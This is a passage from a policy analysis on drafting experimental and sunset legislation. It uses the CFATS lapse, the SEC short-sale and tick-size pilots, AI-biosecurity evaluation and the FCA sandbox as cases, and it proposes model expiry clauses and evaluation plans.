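The Swiss government's conditions for experimental laws, as Flückiger sets them out, are a good base for a checklist. They also require a formal statute for most departures from ordinary law, and a clear legal basis for any serious interference with fundamental rights. Together with the French, Dutch and American requirements, they suggest that a provision authorising an experiment should state:

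1. that the measure is an experiment, and that learning is one of its purposes;
2. what problem the lawmaker believes exists, and what hypothesis the trial will test;
3. which legal requirements the authority may change or suspend, article by article, and which safeguards it may not touch;
4. who can be included, and whether the authority will select them by objective criteria, by lottery or from volunteers;
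5. where the trial applies, when it starts and how long it can last;
6. how the authority can stop the trial early, and how participants return to the ordinary rules;
7. what happens afterwards to permits, contracts and products that date from the trial;
8. who will evaluate the results, by what criteria, against what comparison and with what money;
9. which results would lead the authority to extend, change or abandon the rule, and who must make that decision.

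## Writing the expiry clause

A sunset clause can be a single sentence. The one for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a US programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists, provided only that the programme's authority "shall terminate" four years after the statute took effect (U.S. Code, 2017). Congress postponed the date three times but failed to postpone it a fourth time in July 2023. A longer clause could have specified which duties would end, who could keep them going and what would happen to the files.

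### How CFATS lapsed

Congress created the programme in 2006. Plants with large enough stocks of any of more than 300 listed chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, ran the programme. By 2023 it had classed about 3,200 plants as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Those plants had to meet 18 security standards, on matters from fences to background checks, and CISA was supposed to inspect them every two years.

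Congress tended to renew the programme late. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes* lists a 15-month extension in January 2019, another to 23 July 2020 in the pandemic relief act, and a third to July 2023, which became law one day before the second ran out. In July 2023, two days before the programme was due to expire, Representative Pallone complained that Congress had "come down to the wire again". The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two more years. But a motion to consider the bill failed in the Senate on 26 July, shortly before a recess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023).

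Senator Rand Paul argued that day that the programme burdened business and duplicated the work of other agencies. His claim of duplication had some support. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021), an earlier report with the same title, had found that at least 550 of 3,300 plants, about one in six, also came under other federal programmes. GAO had also found in 2018 that DHS's performance metric did not capture whether security measures made a plant less vulnerable once they were in place, so both sides had little evidence about what the programme achieved.

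As soon as the programme lapsed, plants no longer had to report their chemicals or follow their security plans. CISA cancelled its inspections and told inspectors that they could not process reports or deal with emails about the programme, an official of their union said in Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. About 100 inspectors moved to a voluntary advice scheme.

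Murray (2023), CISA's head of chemical security, estimated in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that at least 200 more plants had acquired dangerous chemicals in the first four months of the lapse. Inspectors had been making 160 visits a month and finding security gaps in more than a third of them, so hundreds of gaps had probably gone unnoticed. CISA had also been checking 9,000 names a month against the government's terrorist watchlist, so plants had decided whether to give about 36,000 people access without that check. Murray thought the checks would probably have caught a suspected terrorist in that time. This is plausible, since DHS later counted 13 matches among about 500,000 people, or roughly one in 38,000. However, CISA was campaigning to get the programme back, and a watchlist match doesn't show that an attack was prevented.

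More than three years later, Congress has not restored the programme. GAO reported in September 2026 that CISA had never assessed the effects of the lapse, and that the old inspection data were no longer reliable enough to analyse. CISA's active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, because of general job cuts rather than the lapse. GAO recommended a voluntary scheme for checking names against the watchlist, but DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

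### What should expire

The CFATS clause ended every duty at once, including the checks of names against the watchlist. A company can maintain its own fences, but only the government can run those checks. They cost CISA about $500,000 a year and had little to do with Paul's complaints about barriers to business. If the clause had given each duty its own expiry date, Congress could have let the disputed ones end and kept the checks.

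A drafter can go further and put an expiry date on a single entry in a list. In a gene synthesis screening law, for example, each DNA sequence added on preliminary evidence could drop off the list after two years unless the regulator confirmed it, while smallpox stayed on permanently. Regulators can also put expiry dates in individual regulations. Under a 2025 executive order, the US energy regulator FERC gave various rules a conditional expiry date of 5 December 2026, with extensions of up to five years at a time. A month before that date, it sent another rule on the subject to the White House for review. Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends ‘Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting’ Final Rule to OMB* (2026) suggests that this rule may have been meant to extend some of the earlier ones.

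The legislature can also let only a delegated power expire. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission adopt delegated acts, which amend or supplement parts of the law, for example by adding to its list of high-risk uses. Article 97 grants these powers for five years at a time. If the European Parliament or the Council of member state governments revokes a power, the delegated acts already in force remain valid. Firms therefore keep the rules they have adapted to, but the Commission can no longer use the power to correct outdated thresholds in them.

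### The default, the vote and the number of renewals

The most important choice is what happens if nobody acts. The variants below differ in that default and in how hard it is to override.

| Variant | If nobody acts | What it takes to change that | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard sunset | The rule ends | An ordinary vote to renew it | Accidental lapse |
| Review clause | The rule continues | A new law to repeal it | Legislators can ignore the review |
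| Tacit renewal | The rule continues for another term | An objection by a named body before a deadline | Renewal by habit |
| Cap on renewals | The rule ends, at the latest after its last permitted renewal | An ordinary vote until the cap, then a new law | Legislators can lift their own cap |
| Supermajority | The rule ends | A vote of, say, two-thirds to renew it | A minority can end a rule that most want |
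| Re-enactment from a blank text | The rule ends | A vote on the whole rule, written out afresh | Slow, so lapses are more likely |

Tacit renewal is the usual choice for delegated powers in the EU. The European Union's *Common Understanding between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission* (2015) offers three standard clauses: a power of indefinite length, a fixed term that renews itself, and a fixed term that simply ends. Under this agreement, a fixed term should in principle renew itself. The AI Act follows this model. Its original delegated powers run until the start of August 2029, and the Commission must report on them at least nine months earlier. The powers then continue for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end, which leaves them about six months to study the report. The powers added by the European Union's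 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, follow the same cycle from 27 July 2026.

In the worked example of the hypothetical testing rule, a temporary rule was worse than a permanent one only if it lapsed by accident. Tacit renewal prevents that. It also makes the power much easier to end than a review clause would, because an objection from either Parliament or the Council is enough, whereas repeal would need a new law. But either institution can already revoke the power at any time, so the five-year date mainly gives them a report and an occasion to consider it. The report is a weak safeguard, because under Article 97 the power continues even if the Commission has not written one. If renewal depended on the report, an agency that wanted to keep its power would have a reason to write it, but a government hostile to the rule could end the rule by not writing the report.

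Supermajority requirements for renewal are poorly suited to safety rules. They protect against careless renewal by giving a minority a veto, but a minority that objects to a rule's cost can then end it without persuading the majority. A different voting threshold would not have saved CFATS either. The 409 to 1 vote in the House would satisfy any supermajority requirement, and the programme lapsed because the bill never came to a vote in the Senate. A guaranteed vote before the expiry date would have helped more than any rule about the size of the majority.

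CFATS also illustrates the case for starting from a blank text. In 2014 Congress wrote the programme a new statute, which kept most of the existing regulation but added a faster way for lower-risk plants to get their plans approved. The three later extensions changed only the date in that statute. The 2023 bill would have done the same, and Pallone defended it as a way to give committees time to consider improvements. Legislators need to pay even less attention to the rule itself when its extension is part of a larger bill. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026), for instance, reports that on 2 September 2026 a stopgap spending law extended the US environmental agency's authority to charge fees under the main chemicals statute.

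Rewriting a rule from scratch forces legislators to defend each part of it again, but the drafting takes months. A sensible compromise is to allow one renewal by changing the expiry date and require a full new text for any later renewal. Such a limit binds an agency more firmly than a legislature, which can usually repeal the limit in the same bill that renews the rule.

### Clauses that depend on evidence

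Setting an expiry date means guessing when the evidence will be ready. A clause can instead make expiry depend on the evidence itself. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended an "if-then" strategy of this kind for biological AI models in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). They reasoned that a model cannot learn what is missing from its training data. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 known structures. New datasets are therefore an early sign of new capabilities, and governments can watch for them rather than predict what models will do.

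The strategy is a series of if-then steps. If researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and disease severity, officials should test whether AI models can predict or design that severity. If a model could predictably generate a new virus that can replicate, officials should assess the risk of a weapon. Capabilities that pass a set threshold would trigger risk assessment and mitigation. The committee found that no tool available at the time could design a virus from scratch, and it wanted to avoid restrictions based on forecasts.

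*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary on the report, praises this as a pragmatic approach to regulation. But the committee's examples start monitoring or assessment and impose no duty on any developer. Turning one into law takes much more precise wording. Suppose a laboratory uses a model to design viruses that infect only bacteria, and one design in twenty works. Lawyers could argue for years about whether the model "predictably" generates new viruses. Datasets are no easier to define because, as the National Academies concede, nobody can yet calculate how much data a model needs.

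Test results make better triggers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* cites a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that current screening tools could miss dangerous DNA sequences designed by AI. A statute could require stricter screening if more than, say, 5% of such sequences got past the tools in an official test.

A statute needs to name who decides whether the trigger has been met, just as the National Academies wanted the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute to develop the strategy. Neither the regulator nor the developers are ideal. A regulator may want to keep its programme, while developers hold much of the evidence and have money at stake. It is better to have a panel of independent scientists make the factual finding and leave the regulator to apply the consequence written in the statute. Legislators should set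 the threshold when they write the clause, for example at 5% of test sequences getting through, so that the panel only has to determine whether the result exceeded it.

Anyone the finding affects should be able to ask for a repeat test within a short period, such as 30 days, and then go to court. Judges would check whether the panel followed the agreed method and had evidence for its result, without redoing the science. They might have to sit in closed session, because a full account of a dangerous capability can itself be dangerous. Existing duties should stay in force during the dispute so that developers can't escape them by suing.

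The opposite problem is a trigger that nobody checks. An agency that has lost three-quarters of its specialists, as CISA did, may never run the test, and then duties won't begin or end when they should. Such a clause therefore needs a fixed timetable for findings and a calendar date on which legislators review the rule, regardless of what the panel has done.

### Setting the term

The term should be long enough for the evidence to become available and for legislators to use it. Drafters can estimate it by adding up the time each stage takes. The figures below are invented for the hypothetical testing rule.

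| Stage | Length in months | Months after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator drafts the detailed rules, consults and adopts them | 18 | 0–18 |
| Developers prepare to comply | 6 | 18–24 |
| Duties apply and evaluators collect data | 24 | 24–48 |
| Evaluators analyse the data and publish a report | 6 | 48–54 |
| Legislators hold hearings, draft a bill and vote | 12 | 54–66 |
| Reserve for delays | 6 | 66–72 |

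The time for data collection depends on how fast cases arrive. If developers release about 30 covered models a year and the evaluators need 60 test results, data collection takes two years, which brings the total term to six years. A three-year term would end after only twelve months of data collection, before anyone had analysed the results.

Rule-making is the hardest stage to predict. A 2022 US law told CISA to make rules requiring companies to report cyberattacks. CISA proposed the rules in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version, and sent it to the White House only in October 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026). If the rules for the hypothetical law took 54 months instead of 18, a six-year term counted from enactment would leave twelve months for data, analysis and a vote. The term should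 instead run from the day the duties first apply, which makes it four years in this timetable. Parts of a programme that start later may need their own dates. CISA began checking names for the riskiest plants in 2015 and for all high-risk plants only in 2019, so a review of the whole programme in 2016, for example, would have come far too early to judge the name checks.

The regulator should then publish the expiry date as a calendar date, because people can miscount the period. The 2014 CFATS statute was enacted on 18 December 2014, took effect 30 days later and was to expire four years after taking effect. By a strict count, it expired on 17 January 2019, a day before the extension became law.

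The expiry date should also fall when legislators are at work, not around the summer break, as it did for CFATS, which expired in late July. The EU's common understanding on delegated acts protects the time for objections by stopping the Commission from sending most of these acts to Parliament and the Council between 15 July and 20 August, or over Christmas and New Year.

A longer term also has a drawback in a fast-moving field, because early test results go out of date. By the vote in month 66, the earliest results would describe models three and a half years old. Evaluators should repeat the most important tests on the newest models shortly before the vote.

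### What remains after expiry

An expiry clause should state what happens to permits, data and unfinished cases when the rule ends. After CFATS lapsed, plant guards could still inspect existing security credentials, but CISA could no longer confirm that they were valid. The clause should say whether a permit stays valid until its own end date, ends with the rule, or converts into a permit under the ordinary law. It should also say whether the regulator can finish open investigations and penalise earlier breaches, because otherwise a developer under investigation in the rule's last year has a strong incentive to stall.

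Data matter most if legislators may want to bring the rule back. The old CFATS records are no longer in a reliable form, so part of the evidence on whether the programme worked is lost. Files on biological AI models may also describe how to do something dangerous, so the duty to keep them secret must continue after the rule expires.

### A model clause

This version of the hypothetical rule adds a duty to file quarterly reports, and only that duty has an expiry date. The clause could read as follows, with the reason after each part.

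1. *The duties to test models and to restrict access remain in force until a statute repeals them, subject to paragraph 6.* These duties get a review clause because an accidental gap in them could do permanent harm.

2. *The reporting duty expires four years after it first applies. The regulator must publish the calendar date within 14 days of the duty's start. If the date falls in a recess, the duty expires 30 sitting days after the recess ends.* The term comes from the timetable, and developers can plan around a published date.

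3. *At least 18 months before that date, an independent evaluator must publish a report on all three duties. At least six months before it, the legislature must vote on whether to renew the reporting duty and whether to keep, change or repeal the other two.* The vote prevents a repeat of what happened to CFATS in the Senate. A statute may not be able to force it, so the legislature's own rules of procedure should contain the same deadline.

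4. *The legislature may renew the reporting duty once by changing the date, for no more than three years. Any later renewal must set out the duty in full.* Legislators get one easy extension if the evidence is late, and after that they must justify the text again.

5. *If the legislature has held no vote on renewal by the expiry date, the reporting duty continues for six months, once only.* This is a small dose of tacit renewal. It covers a crisis or a crowded agenda, but a vote against renewal still ends the duty on time.

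6. *Each year a scientific panel must test listed classes of model by a published method. If a class scores below the threshold in two successive years, the access duty ends for that class after 90 days. If an unlisted class scores above it in one test, the testing and access duties apply to that class after 30 days.* The panel may test unlisted classes whenever it sees cause. Restrictions arrive faster than they go because nobody can recall a published model.

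7. *Within 30 days of a finding, any developer it affects, or any member of the public, may request a repeat test and may then appeal to a court. Until the dispute ends, existing duties continue, and new duties begin on the date in paragraph 6.* Letting the public appeal matters because developers will challenge only the findings that restrict them.

8. *Expiry does not affect penalties for earlier breaches, open investigations or duties of confidentiality. The regulator must keep all reports and test results in a secure, usable form for ten years.* Developers then gain nothing by running out the clock, and a later legislature can still learn from the rule.

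## Building an evaluation that can change the decision

The model clause requires an independent evaluator to report 18 months before the reporting duty expires. Whether that report can change the vote depends mostly on what the drafters decide before the rule starts. An evaluator who begins work in year three will find no comparison group, records in many different formats, and a regulator and developers who define success differently.

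Legislatures seldom prepare this well. Bar-Siman-Tov (2018), in *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance*, used several empirical methods to study how Israel's parliament, the Knesset, uses temporary laws. Their share of all legislation rose from 3.49% in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Bar-Siman-Tov found that legislators' use of these laws differed widely from the scholarly picture of them as experiments. Most of those studied did expire, but expiry alone doesn't show that legislators learned from them, since a law can end because its purpose has passed or because nobody remembered to extend it. The study covers only one parliament, and others may do better.

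Even laws called "experiments" often produce little useful evidence. Ranchordás describes a 2012 Dutch law that lifted controls on dental prices as a trial. It applied to the whole country at once, so no patients stayed under the old price controls for comparison. Political pressure then ended the trial early, on almost no evidence. Another Dutch experiment let universities give doctoral candidates scholarships instead of employment contracts, but only the University of Groningen took part. If results there improved, the cause could be the scholarships or something else in Groningen. Even a clear result might not hold at other universities.

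Ranchordás argues that such flaws are legal as well as scientific. The knowledge an experiment produces is the justification for treating people unequally, so a trial that can't produce knowledge lacks that justification.

### What to settle before the rule starts

Drafters should fix seven things in the statute or in a published plan before anyone has to comply:

1. The question, in a form that has an answer. "Does the rule work?" is too vague. "Do quarterly reports lead developers to repair weak safeguards sooner than yearly ones?" will do.
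2. One main outcome measure and a short list of others, so that nobody can search the data afterwards for a flattering number.
3. A comparison group that lives under a different rule during the same period.
4. Data duties: who records what, from which day and in which format. They must cover the comparison group too, which has the least reason to cooperate.
5. The evaluator, its budget and who can dismiss it. The regulator should not choose, because the evaluation judges its work as well.
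6. The publication date, with no power for the regulator or the industry to postpone it.
7. The result that would count against renewal, and what follows if the result is inconclusive.

Drafters are most likely to skip the last item, because it requires supporters of a rule to say in advance what would change their minds. Without it, supporters can read a null result as proof that the rule deters misuse, and opponents can read the same result as proof that there was no misuse to deter.

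### Lifting the short-sale rules

The SEC has run two trials that met many of these conditions. The first concerned short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. From 1938, the "tick test" broadly allowed short sales on the main US exchanges only when the price had last moved up. Nasdaq had a looser version from 1994. One argument for these tests was that they prevented bear raids, in which short sellers deliberately drive a price down.

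In July 2004 the SEC announced that it would suspend short-sale price tests for a third of the shares in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US companies. The trial began in May 2005 under a rule called Regulation SHO. According to the staff evaluation, SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007), the SEC sorted the shares by exchange and trading volume and took every third one, starting with the second. The selection was not strictly random, but it left little room for favouritism, and the two groups were statistically similar before the trial. The SEC had also named the options it was considering: drop the tests for some or all shares, adopt one uniform test, or leave the rules alone. It gave no comparable account of its plans for the fee pilot that the D.C. Circuit later struck down.

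Short selling rose in the pilot shares, so the old tests had been constraining it. The total number of shares sold short and not yet bought back did not change. On the first day, pilot shares on the New York and American exchanges returned 0.24 percentage points less than the control shares, but over six months the two groups had similar returns. Share prices of smaller companies became somewhat more volatile within the day.

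Nobody can observe a bear raid directly, so the staff looked for the price pattern a raid should produce, a sharp fall that soon reverses. If lifting the tests had encouraged raids, such falls should have become more common in the pilot shares than sharp rises that soon reversed. Over five-minute periods, both became more common to about the same degree, and over half-hour periods the difference from the control shares disappeared. One of the 32 half-hour comparisons was significant at the usual 5% level, but the staff rightly dismissed it because one or two would be expected by chance.

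The evaluation changed the decision. SEC staff told the Commission that the studies gave "clear economic support" for removing the tests, and the Commission removed all of them in July 2007. Outsiders could check the case for removal because nine exchanges and self-regulatory bodies had published data on individual short sales, and four outside research teams had studied the trial.

Less than three years later, the SEC brought back a restriction on short selling. Share prices had fallen steeply in the financial crisis, and many members of the public had asked the SEC to act against short sellers. The SEC's *Amendments to Regulation SHO*, adopted in 2010, apply a new price test to a share that falls 10% from the previous day's close, for the rest of that day and the next. Two commissioners dissented, according to WilmerHale's *The Return of a Short Sale Price Test*. The SEC decided not to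 pilot the new rule first.

There is little evidence that the pilot misled the SEC. Markets abroad that had kept their short-sale tests also fell, and studies of earlier crashes had generally found that the tick test did not stop short selling in extreme declines. The pilot's weakness was its timing. The staff's data ended in October 2005, and the SEC later classed 2004 to 2006 as a period of low volatility. On an average day in those years, about 1.3% of shares would have triggered the 2010 rule, compared with about 4% between April 2001 and September 2009. Before the tests were removed, the New York Stock Exchange had raised the possibility of unusually rapid declines, but the pilot provided little evidence about them. An evaluation plan should therefore list the conditions that may not occur during the trial and the evidence that will be used in their place.

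The trial also offers two smaller lessons, about allowing enough time for evaluation and choosing outcomes in advance. The SEC had planned to end the trial in April 2006, but its staff published a draft evaluation only that September, so it extended the trial to August 2007. *The SEC's Short Sale Experiment* (2024) gives the actual end as 5 July 2007, when the permanent change took effect. Researchers meanwhile reused the data and credited the trial with a wide range of indirect effects. *The SEC's Short Sale Experiment* tested the three mechanisms they cited most often, including managers' fear of short sellers, and found no evidence for any of them. Unsupported claims like these tend to appear when researchers choose the outcomes after the experiment.

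### Widening the tick

The second trial, the Tick Size Pilot, was better randomised than the first, but its measures matched its question less well. US exchanges switched to pricing shares in single cents in 2000 and 2001. Critics believed this had made trading in small companies less profitable for dealers and so had discouraged companies from going public. New listings had fallen from 849 in 1996 to 87 in 2003 and stayed below 300 a year since. Under pressure from Congress, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, to test a minimum price step, or tick, of five cents.

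Rosenblatt Securities' *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program* (2018) describes the pilot, which covered 2,399 stocks of smaller companies. The organisers sorted the stocks by company size, share price and trading volume, then drew three test groups of 400 at random and left the rest as controls. In the first group, traders could quote prices only in five-cent steps. In the second, they also had to trade in those steps, with some exceptions. The third group had both rules, plus a limit on matching an exchange's best price elsewhere. The new steps applied from October 2016 and were due to last two years.

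| Change from before the pilot | Control | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best buying and selling prices | +0.7% | +14% | +14% | +24% |
| Shares on offer at the best price | +25% | +335% | +369% | +471% |
| Average daily trading volume | +20% | −3% | +8% | +18% |

The last row shows why a control group matters. Trading rose by 18% in the third group, but it also rose by 20% in the control group, perhaps because interest in small companies grew after the 2016 presidential election. Without the control group, an evaluator would have credited the third group's rules with the 18% rise.

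Investors could buy or sell more shares at the best price, but that price was worse. For shares in the first group that had traded with very small gaps between buying and selling prices, the gap nearly tripled. Rindi and Werner (2017), in *U.S. Tick Size Pilot*, found that the wider tick raised costs for investors who place small orders for immediate execution. Pachare and Rainer (2018), in *Does the Tick Size Affect Stock Prices?*, found that share prices did not react significantly when the organisers announced the groups, so investors apparently did not expect the companies to gain or lose much.

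The pilot did not answer the question about new listings because it randomised only shares that were already trading, not companies deciding whether to go public. To answer it, the SEC would have had to promise some private companies a wider tick in advance and see whether they were more likely to list than the rest.

The choice of evaluator was also weak. The exchanges and FINRA, which had to run the pilot, hired Rosenblatt themselves, 14 months after the new steps took effect. The exchanges had a commercial interest in the third group's rules, which pushed trading onto exchanges. The randomisation and detailed data limited how far anyone could bias the results, but a legislature should not have to rely on these safeguards alone.

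The SEC did not keep the five-cent tick. In 2024 it instead adopted a half-cent tick for some shares. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) postponed compliance to November 2027.

### Why counting catastrophes fails

Both pilots produced an enormous number of trades to analyse. A rule against catastrophic biological harm will, with luck, produce no catastrophes to count.

Suppose five years pass under the hypothetical rule without an AI-assisted attack. If attacks come at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in five years is *e*<sup>−5*r*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, about 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6 attacks a year. Five years without an attack are therefore compatible with an average rate of six a decade. Lowering the bound to one a century would take about 300 years without an attack.

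Without any rule, an attack that happens once a century on average has about a 95% chance of not occurring in a given five-year period. If a rule halved the risk, that chance would be 97.5%. Someone who initially thought the rule was equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing should therefore raise their confidence that it works from 50% to 50.6% after five years without an attack. An attack would be more informative, but it should lower their confidence only to about 34%, and the political debate would probably be over by then. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), showing that the rule had halved a once-a-century risk would take nearly 5,000 years of data before the rule and as many after it.

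Including more countries would add data, but those without the rule would not be a clean control group. A pathogen released where there is no rule can cross into a country that has one, and a developer that restricts its model to satisfy one government may restrict it everywhere. The models, their users and the defences against disease would also change during the evaluation.

The SEC's treatment of bear raids suggests a better approach: find events that happen often and are steps toward the harm. For AI-bio rules, these events include a novice completing a laboratory task, a dangerous test order getting past a screening tool, and an unqualified applicant gaining access to a restricted model.

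### Trials with novices

The best public example of such a measurement is the randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together modelled the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The chatbots ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

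Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The chatbot group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Its members also got further through almost every stage of the work. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

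The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6% to 12% with 80% power would take about 350 people in each group. The pooled estimate is more informative because it combines the success rates on all five tasks, but the researchers chose that analysis after the main results proved too sparse.

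A larger trial would still have other limits. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and did not ask them to obtain materials or to join the tasks into one project. The participants were novices, and a trained biologist might gain more or less from the chatbots. The trial also measured the threat but did not test any rule, so an evaluator who wanted to know whether safeguards work would need another group using the chatbots with the safeguards switched on.

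Results like these quickly become outdated. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the eight-week trial ended, and the paper appeared six months after it ended. Anthropic's judgment of Mythos 5.1 later in 2026 was less reassuring, but it concerns a newer model and so doesn't contradict the trial. Still, a legislator who relied on the trial alone in late 2026 would be voting on evidence about models from mid-2025. The researchers also warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

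### Screening errors, delays and costs

Screening is easier to test. An evaluator can send gene synthesis firms disguised test orders and count how many dangerous ones get through. In a hypothetical test where 20 of 400 dangerous orders got through, the true miss rate would probably lie between 3% and 8%. The evaluator should also count false alarms, because nearly all customers are legitimate. A tool that wrongly flags 2% of harmless orders raises 2,000 false alarms per 100,000, and tired staff may start approving flagged orders without checking them properly.

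A miss rate applies only to the kinds of sequence the testers thought of. It doesn't measure how many real attackers place orders, or whether they would go to a firm that doesn't screen. It also becomes outdated as design tools improve, because test sequences made with last year's AI models may be easier to catch than those this year's models can produce. The evaluator must therefore renew part of the test set every year, and keep part of it fixed to tell whether a higher miss rate comes from worse screening or a harder test.

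To measure delays to research, the evaluator can record how long legitimate users wait for an order or for access to a model, and compare those waits with the waits for similar products outside the rule. The average alone may make a rule look harmless when it delays most people by a day and a few by six months. Waiting times also leave out projects that researchers never started because they expected to be refused. The evaluator can survey researchers about those projects, though people who dislike the rule have a reason to exaggerate. Old figures mislead here too, because waits usually shorten once staff have learned the procedure and lengthen if applications surge.

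A revised estimate of compliance costs can change the decision even without new evidence about the threat. In the worked example, the hypothetical rule cost 50 a year and prevented an expected 60 of harm (a 0.3 probability of preventing 200). If the true cost were 65, the rule would no longer be worth keeping at that probability. Developers know their costs best but have an incentive to overstate them before a vote, so auditors should check staff hours at a sample of firms. They should separate setup costs from ongoing costs, because only ongoing costs matter for renewal. Data from existing developers still omit companies that the rule kept out of the market, and last year's costs may overstate future costs if testing becomes cheaper.

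### An evaluation plan for the hypothetical rule

The plan below fits the model clause, under which only the quarterly reporting duty expires. Months run from the day the duties first apply, and all figures are invented.

The legislature's audit office appoints the evaluator before month 0 and sets aside its whole budget, so that neither the regulator nor a developer can cut the evaluator's funding. The evaluator publishes its methods and writes its analysis code before it sees any results. Hong's team did the same and published within six months of finishing, whereas the SEC's staff took almost eleven months to produce a draft after their last data. Because the raw data may be dangerous, the evaluator can't release them as the exchanges did. Instead, a second team repeats the main analysis in a secure facility.

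| Question | Comparison and main measure | Result that counts against the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Do quarterly reports improve safeguards? | A lottery assigns each new model to quarterly or yearly reports; the evaluator makes an unannounced check six months after release | The quarterly group's pass rate is less than 15 percentage points higher: do not renew the reporting duty |
| Does restricting access withhold anything useful? | Two random groups of 160 people attempt harmless stand-in tasks, one with a covered model and one without | The trial rules out an advantage of 15 points or more: consider repealing the access duty |
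| Do access checks stop unqualified people? | 200 fictitious applicants | More than 10 get access: tighten the checks |
| Do they hold up legitimate research? | Waiting times, compared with models just below the capability threshold | More than one applicant in ten waits over 30 days longer: simplify the checks |
| What does the rule cost? | Audited staff hours at a sample of developers | More than 60 a year: reconsider which duties are worth keeping |

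The lottery needs a basis in the statute. It varies only how often developers report, so every covered model stays under the testing and access duties. At 30 new models a year, about 45 will come out early enough for a six-month check before data collection ends in month 24. With a sample this small, quarterly reports would pass the 15-point test roughly 15% of the time even if they made no difference, and would fail it about as often if they raised the pass rate from 40% to 70%. Developers with models in both groups may also improve all of them at once, which would hide part of the effect. The checks are unannounced because of a caveat in the SEC's evaluation that would-be manipulators may behave well while they know someone is watching.

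In the access trial, the group without the covered model still has the internet and every AI tool outside the rule, as a refused applicant would. The difference between the groups therefore shows what the access duty keeps from people. If older or foreign models do the job equally well, the duty imposes burdens but withholds very little. With 160 people in each group, the trial could detect a rise in success from 55% to 70%. If the covered model gave no advantage, the trial would have about a three-in-four chance of ruling out a 15-point advantage.

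The first two rows put the burden of proof on different sides. Supporters of the reporting duty have to show a benefit, since legislators can restore that duty later if they were wrong to drop it. For the access duty, an inconclusive result leaves the rule in place, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. With Hong's range of 0.74 to 2.62, a rule's supporters could not prove that chatbots help and its opponents could not prove that they don't, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose.

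The third and fourth rows lead to repairs rather than repeal. If fictitious applicants get in easily, the checks are bad, but this is not evidence that the threat is small.

The evaluator publishes its report by month 30, and the legislature must vote by month 42. New models could overturn the findings in that year, so between months 36 and 40 the evaluator repeats the access trial with the newest covered model, using only the task that best separated the two groups in the first trial. If the model now gives a clear advantage, the new result replaces the old one.

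## Running a regulatory sandbox from application to exit

A regulatory sandbox works with one firm and one product at a time, whereas the evaluation plan for the hypothetical rule needs two years of data on dozens of models. Britain's FCA publishes its sandbox procedure in enough detail to follow a project from application to exit. The project here is a hypothetical start-up's software that reads customers' bank data and recommends how they should pay off their debts. Debt advice is a regulated activity, and the start-up doesn't know how rules written for human advisers apply to software.

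### One project, step by step

The FCA used to invite applications in rounds but now takes them all year. Its *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* require a product that falls within the FCA's remit, is genuinely new, benefits consumers, is ready for testing and needs the sandbox. The start-up should think hardest about need. An applicant's case is weaker if it already has a supervisor who could answer its question, or if its business fits easily within existing rules. *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* also discourages applications from firms that want an endorsement rather than help with regulation.

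Staff first check the application, usually within two to three weeks. A firm that fails at this stage gets no detailed feedback and cannot appeal. A panel of senior decision makers then takes another 8 to 12 weeks to consider the rest. Firms are now less likely to be accepted than they were. The FCA (2026) reported, in response to a freedom of information request, 629 applications and 172 acceptances up to the end of 2023, or 27%. In the year to March 2026 it had 142 applications and 14 acceptances, or 10%, although that share may rise because some decisions were still pending.

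If the panel accepts its application, the start-up has about four weeks to settle the details of its test with a case officer. Under the FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, the plan should contain a timeline with milestones, measures of success, limits on the test's duration and on the number of customers or transactions, safeguards, a risk assessment and an exit strategy. The start-up might propose 300 customers over six months, and count the test as a success if a qualified debt adviser would have approved at least 95% of the software's recommendations.

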